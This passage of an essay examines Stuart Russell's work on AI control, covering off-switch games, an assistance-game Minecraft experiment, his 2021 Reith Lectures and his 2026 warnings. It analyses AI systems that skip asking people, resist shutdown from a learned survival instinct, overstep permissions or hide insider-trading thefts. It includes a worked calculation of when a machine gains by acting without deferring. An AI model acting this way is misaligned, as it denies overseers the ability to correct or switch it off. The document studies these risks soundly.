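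If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. Full communication therefore solves the problem, but partial communication may not. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which a machine that always deferred would almost never defer once it was allowed one extra message. In other games, the machine deferred less when the person was better informed. A machine that knew everything the person knew, including the person's preferences, would never need to defer.

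Bypassing the person serves their interests in these games, at least on average. But the guarantee is weakest when the machine knows far more than the person, which is when people most need an off switch. A person who sees only that the assistant acted without asking can't tell whether it had a good reason.

### A larger test

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals and used unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

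A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own contribution barely helped. The team warned that this could also be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the person's next move. It then uses those predictions to search through possible actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The researchers trained it with a simulated person, which they based on 18 recorded building sessions by five people, combined with a planning program.

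The simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26% of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human expert, built about 3% and hardly reduced the person's work. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself.

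The results are good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals, but much weaker evidence about the control problem. The person in the experiment has a blueprint, and the number of misplaced blocks shows exactly how far the house is from it. Nobody has a comparable measure of everything a person cares about. The experiment also had no off switch for the assistant to disable. Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work and suggested using a second model to judge whether the assistant had completed a task, though that model could also be wrong about what the person wanted.

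### Russell's doubts about "alignment"

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety tests, including on honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

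In InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell said he regretted the term "value alignment", which he had first used in 2014. He said it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that matched them perfectly and knew exactly what they wanted. He considers such a machine unattainable, but his own proposal never required one. It starts from the assumption that the machine doesn't know what people want. The remarks reported in the article therefore don't suggest that he has given up on his own programme, although its headline makes it sound that way.

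Russell still criticized giving machines fixed objectives. He said this had worked in laboratories, where a robot that could only roll around the building might be told to go to the lift or fetch a visitor, and people could foresee most of the consequences. He compared giving a fixed objective to a powerful system in the outside world with King Midas's wish for everything he touched to turn to gold, after which Midas lost his food, drink and family.

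Russell also said it was a mistake to treat alignment as a single process after which people could leave a system to run by itself. That view is consistent with a machine that keeps learning from people. It is harder to reconcile with the findings of Milli and colleagues, whose robot obeyed less as it learned more, so outside checks would still be needed even if engineers built the kind of machine he wants. He criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and called instead for compulsory government certification before release, like that for passenger aircraft. Under his proposal, OpenAI, which made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra itself, would have needed a certificate to release it.

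## The 2021 Reith Lectures and the Guardian's later coverage

In 2021, two years after *Human Compatible* came out, Russell took its argument to national radio in the BBC's Reith Lectures. The BBC invites a leading figure to give the lectures each year, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series in 1948. Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist to give them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). His series, "Living with Artificial Intelligence", was broadcast on Radio 4 and the World Service. The broadcaster Anita Anand chaired the four lectures, and Russell took audience questions after each one.

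| Lecture | Venue | First broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| The Biggest Event in Human History | London | 1 December 2021 |
| The Future Role of AI in Warfare | Manchester | 8 December 2021 |
| AI in the Economy | Edinburgh | 15 December 2021 |
| AI: A Future for Humans | Newcastle | 22 December 2021 |

Russell had complained about how newspapers treated his subject, and he saw the lectures as a chance to do better. In *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), an announcement from UKRI, Britain's research funding body, he said AI was all over the media but there were few opportunities to explain it in depth. The book had dealt with weapons and jobs as well as the control problem, but the lectures gave each a full programme. Radio listeners therefore heard in one series the two worries that Sample had reported separately in 2017 and 2019.

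### General-purpose AI, and the rules for companies

The first lecture traced thinking about AI back to Aristotle and asked whether the fears in popular films were well founded, according to BBC Radio 4's *The Biggest Event in Human History*. Much of it would have been familiar to readers of the book. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a socialist magazine's summary of all four lectures, says he explained the standard model and dismissed machine consciousness as beside the point. He also said general-purpose AI could raise everybody's living standard "in a sustainable way to a respectable level".

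Russell then applied the standard model to companies, which some people call profit-maximising algorithms. He thought it silly to blame companies for the results, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and wanted people to change the rules. The comparison suits a general audience, since most people have seen a company chase profit while harming something its accounts leave out. It is also less frightening than his argument about machines, because governments can still fine a company or rewrite company law, while the control problem is about a machine that people could no longer correct.

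A badly chosen goal can do harm well before AI becomes superintelligent. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave Prospect magazine the example of a machine told to sell more IVF treatment. It might learn to encourage people to put off having children, because some of them would then need IVF later. Only a very villainous person would think of this, Rahwan said, but the machine's builders might not know it was happening. Russell's climate machine also talks people out of having children, but Rahwan's example only requires a system that can influence many customers and is rewarded for sales.

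Many AI scientists thought general-purpose AI was too far off to worry about. Russell answered, as he had in the book, that it was prudent to prepare anyway. In a column, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of groups that work on internet policy, agreed about preparing but objected to a debate that jumps from today's narrow systems to a distant future and ignores the period in between. APC argued that what governments regulate now limits what they will be able to regulate later. It also argued that the Terminator pictures are misleading because the real issue is how people and machines share decisions, not whether a machine goes rogue. Russell also dislikes the pictures, but he doesn't dismiss the risk of losing control, since he thinks a machine could escape it without any malice.

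### Warfare

In Manchester, Russell returned to the subject of weapons that find and attack people without human supervision. According to the magazine's summary, he told the audience that Russian commentators had dismissed the technology in the film *Slaughterbots* as 30 years away, and that a Turkish firm built such a weapon three weeks later. He also mentioned that a Kargu-2 drone had already been used in Libya. He mainly feared that the weapons would become cheap enough for anyone to buy, making conflicts more likely to start and escalate.

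Russell was hopeful about a ban, and cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, land mines and blinding lasers. Those treaties are fair evidence that governments can agree to give up a type of weapon, but his own campaign had not yet produced one. The summary also describes the entire AI industry as opposed to the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the Turkish firm.

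Scott, a lecturer at De Montfort University, thought the BBC had picked a campaigner and presented him as a neutral expert. Scott timed the recording for a 2022 cyber warfare conference paper, *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*. Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, about 74% of the programme. Ten audience members shared just over seven minutes, nearly five of which went to three speakers from the Ministry of Defence, its research laboratory and Fujitsu's defence business. Scott argued that the format gave a false impression of a free exchange of views.

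The timings don't prove much. Three-quarters of the airtime is not a lot for a lecturer to fill in his own lecture, and Scott concedes that the BBC never called it a debate. The BBC also made a companion series, Radio 4's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, in which the presenters Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry responded to each lecture. For the warfare episode, they brought in Ulrike Franke, who studies the future of war at the European Council on Foreign Relations.

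Scott's criticism of what the lecture left out is stronger. The title referred to AI in warfare generally, but Russell talked almost entirely about one class of weapon. Scott expected Western armies to use AI first for delivering supplies, maintaining vehicles and sifting sensor data for commanders. Combat troops made up only 11% of the US Army's strength in 2005, during the Iraq war, so there is plenty of other work for AI to do. Scott also thought Russell wanted to stop all research on autonomous weapons, and objected that this would prevent anyone from working out how to defend against them. BBC Radio 4's *AI in warfare* describes Russell's aim more loosely, as a system of global control.

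This does little to weaken Russell's argument about scale, since self-driving supply lorries don't make a container full of armed drones any less dangerous. Scott also calls autonomous weapons a "currently non-existent threat" a page after accepting that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya.

### Work, and whether losing control is a given

The third lecture was about jobs. Russell said most experts considered general-purpose AI a "plausible outcome within the next few decades", and asked what people would do for a living if it arrived. The economist John Maynard Keynes had warned of technological unemployment, in which machines take over work faster than people find new uses for their labour. Classical economists called this a fantasy, arguing that machines make things cheaper, so people have more money to spend, and their spending creates other jobs.

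Russell used paintbrushes to explain why he disagreed. Suppose a better brush halves the time it takes to paint a house. If the lower price attracts three times as many customers, painters have 50% more work. But once everybody who wants a painted house has one, the next improvement just halves the work. Economists would reply that the spare painters can move to another trade, but Russell argued that general-purpose AI would push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment", leaving few trades to move to. He expected the gains to go mostly to the already rich, and said he knew of no near-term solution except redistribution.

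This depends on machines being able to do the jobs that people would otherwise move into. Iis Tussyadiah, a University of Surrey professor who studies intelligent systems in service industries, doubted that machines would take all of those jobs. In the university's press release *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021), issued on the day of the broadcast, Tussyadiah said that leisure would be abundant but that people would still be in demand for work with an emotional or social side. Tussyadiah also raised a possibility between full employment and none, in which AI manages how people serve other people.

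Adrian Hilton, the director of Surrey's institute for people-centred AI, had a more basic objection in the same press release, that the lecture "carried the implied assumption that we will lose control to machines". Hilton argued that people can design AI that leaves the right decisions to them and have a responsibility to do so, and that a person should have the final say wherever a decision involves human values.

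This is a bit unfair as a correction of Russell. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's announcement, he argued that people would have less and less control *if* they kept building AI in the current way, and his last lecture was about building it differently. He and Hilton agree that the outcome is up to people, but they seem to differ over how difficult it is to keep control. Hilton treats the human veto as something engineers can decide to include. Russell thinks a capable machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to get round the veto, and Hilton doesn't explain in the short statement how engineers would prevent that.

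### A future for humans

The European Union asked Russell whether it could turn the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into real law. Under those laws, robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Russell said the laws were illogical and unworkable, and offered the three principles from his book instead.

Russell used everyday comparisons to explain his approach on the radio. BBC Radio 4's *AI*, the note for the episode, mentions menus, market research and democracy as existing parallels. All three are ways of finding out what people want before acting. With a menu, for example, a restaurant doesn't have to guess what a customer wants, and it starts cooking only after the customer orders.

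According to the same note, Russell's machines would be cautious, deferential and "willing to be switched off". The magazine's summary makes a stronger claim, that a machine must always allow people to switch it off. The off-switch game supports only the weaker claim, because its machine defers only under certain conditions. A listener who took "willing" to mean "guaranteed" would have been more reassured than the mathematics justifies.

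Russell expected businesses to adopt the principles out of self-interest, because a disaster would bring them bad publicity and compensation claims. But he recognised that companies gain by getting to market first, so he also wanted codes of conduct. APC found this optimistic. Few governments or corporations make decisions that reflect the needs of everyone affected, so it is a lot to expect them to build machines that do. APC also doubted that the United States and China would cooperate as readily as Russell hoped, and pointed out that most countries in the global South have little influence over the technology.

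### What the Guardian published

Nicola Davis's October 2021 interview came out before the BBC broadcast any of the lectures. The opinions in it are Russell's, as they are in Sample's podcast.

In April 2023 Russell wrote an article for the Guardian, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises in *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023). OpenAI had just launched GPT-4, and hundreds of prominent AI researchers had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a pause on "giant AI experiments". Russell explained why they had signed and argued that governments must step in if big technology companies refused to see the risks. According to the summary, he wrote that companies had let loose systems with abilities beyond human capacity. GPT-4 did exceed human capacity in some respects, such as the range of subjects it could write about,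 but it was not superintelligent.

Russell's position on government regulation hardened after the lectures. In 2021 he wanted a treaty on AI weapons, but for other kinds of AI he relied largely on codes of conduct and companies' fear of scandal. By 2023 he no longer trusted the companies to act on their own, and by October 2026 he was calling for compulsory certification.

The Guardian interviewed Russell again in July 2023, this time about schools, before he spoke at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Fox News quoted him as telling the paper that education was "the biggest benefit that we can look for in the next few years". He thought AI tutors might give every child in the world a fairly high-quality education by the end of the decade. Business Insider's *The popularity of AI could spark 'reasonable' fears* (2023) led with the drawback he had described to the Guardian, that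 teachers could reasonably fear schools would employ fewer of them, or none. He said AI could perhaps deliver most of the material up to the end of high school, and that people would still have a role, though a different one from traditional teaching.

This applies Russell's third lecture to a single profession and shows that he offered more than warnings. His topics also depended on the interviewer. SWI swissinfo.ch's *‘In 2023 governments woke up to the realities of AI’* (2023), an interview from the same week in Geneva, was about regulation.

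These pieces aren't enough to show how the Guardian usually covers AI risk, or whether it quotes worried researchers more often than other papers. That would require counting sources and themes across a fixed sample of newspapers and dates, including articles in which Russell does not appear.

### The warnings of November 2026

Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) covers Russell's interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He said that within a year they could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. Users can remove the safeguards, he said, and get the model's help with making biological weapons.

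The worry resembles the one in his Manchester lecture, that technology lets a few people do damage that once took an army. But the remedy he proposed then would be harder to apply to software, because inspectors can look for a drone factory but nobody can recall a program once people have copied it. In 2021 he cited the biological weapons treaty as a reason for hope, but he later feared that software would help people make such weapons despite it. He suggested building a permanent security lock into computer chips during manufacture. Even if engineers managed this, chips already in use would not have the lock.

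His one-year estimate in 2026 was for models good enough to help with one kind of crime, while the much longer "few decades" in the third lecture in 2021 referred to general-purpose AI.

Some of Russell's other concerns had also become more immediate. His 2021 lecture on the economy was about people gradually losing work, but he now warned that AI agents could contribute to a global crash by stealing inside information and trading on it. He said the agents had so far been naive about hiding such thefts but might get better at it. He was also more guarded about AI in schools than he had been in 2023. He said children who hand their thinking over to AI can quickly lose the ability to do it themselves, so a good tutor has to motivate them and not just supply answers.

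A week later he spoke at a summit in New Delhi. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he said that AI systems with this instinct would have reason to attack people first if the systems came under general threat. In 2019 he had argued that a machine needs no such instinct to protect itself, since the coffee robot does so only for the sake of the coffee. A machine that had copied the human wish to survive would resist even when surviving did nothing for its task.

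That would be a problem for his remedy as well. In the off-switch example with a person who never errs, acting at once was worth 2 on average and asking was worth 6. If the robot also puts a value *s* on staying switched on, acting is worth 2 + *s*, and asking is worth 6 + 0.6*s* because the person will switch it off four times in ten. Once *s* is above 10, acting without asking is worth more, even though the robot is just as unsure about what the person wants. Russell's first principle excludes this case, since his machines would have no objective except human preferences, but training a model to imitate people does not.

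It is unclear whether current models have such an instinct. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models, which nearly always stopped when told to, but the tests couldn't detect a model that prevented the request to stop from being sent.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) went further than Russell, who had asked who stays in control as agents gain autonomy. The newspaper answered that it may be no one, and that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had "already crossed the line". An agent that oversteps its permissions has escaped control for the length of a task. This is serious, but people can still shut the agent down and change it, whereas Russell's argument is about permanently losing that ability.

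Russell told ERR that the world needs a universal way to shut down AI agents, although it would be difficult to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, a digital signature marked a shutdown request as genuine, but the model could still disobey it. Russell's code would have to work even if the model disobeyed. In the same interview, he again proposed machines that remain uncertain about their goals, which he had described in 2021 as willing to be switched off. Five years later, he also wanted a way to shut down machines that would not allow it.
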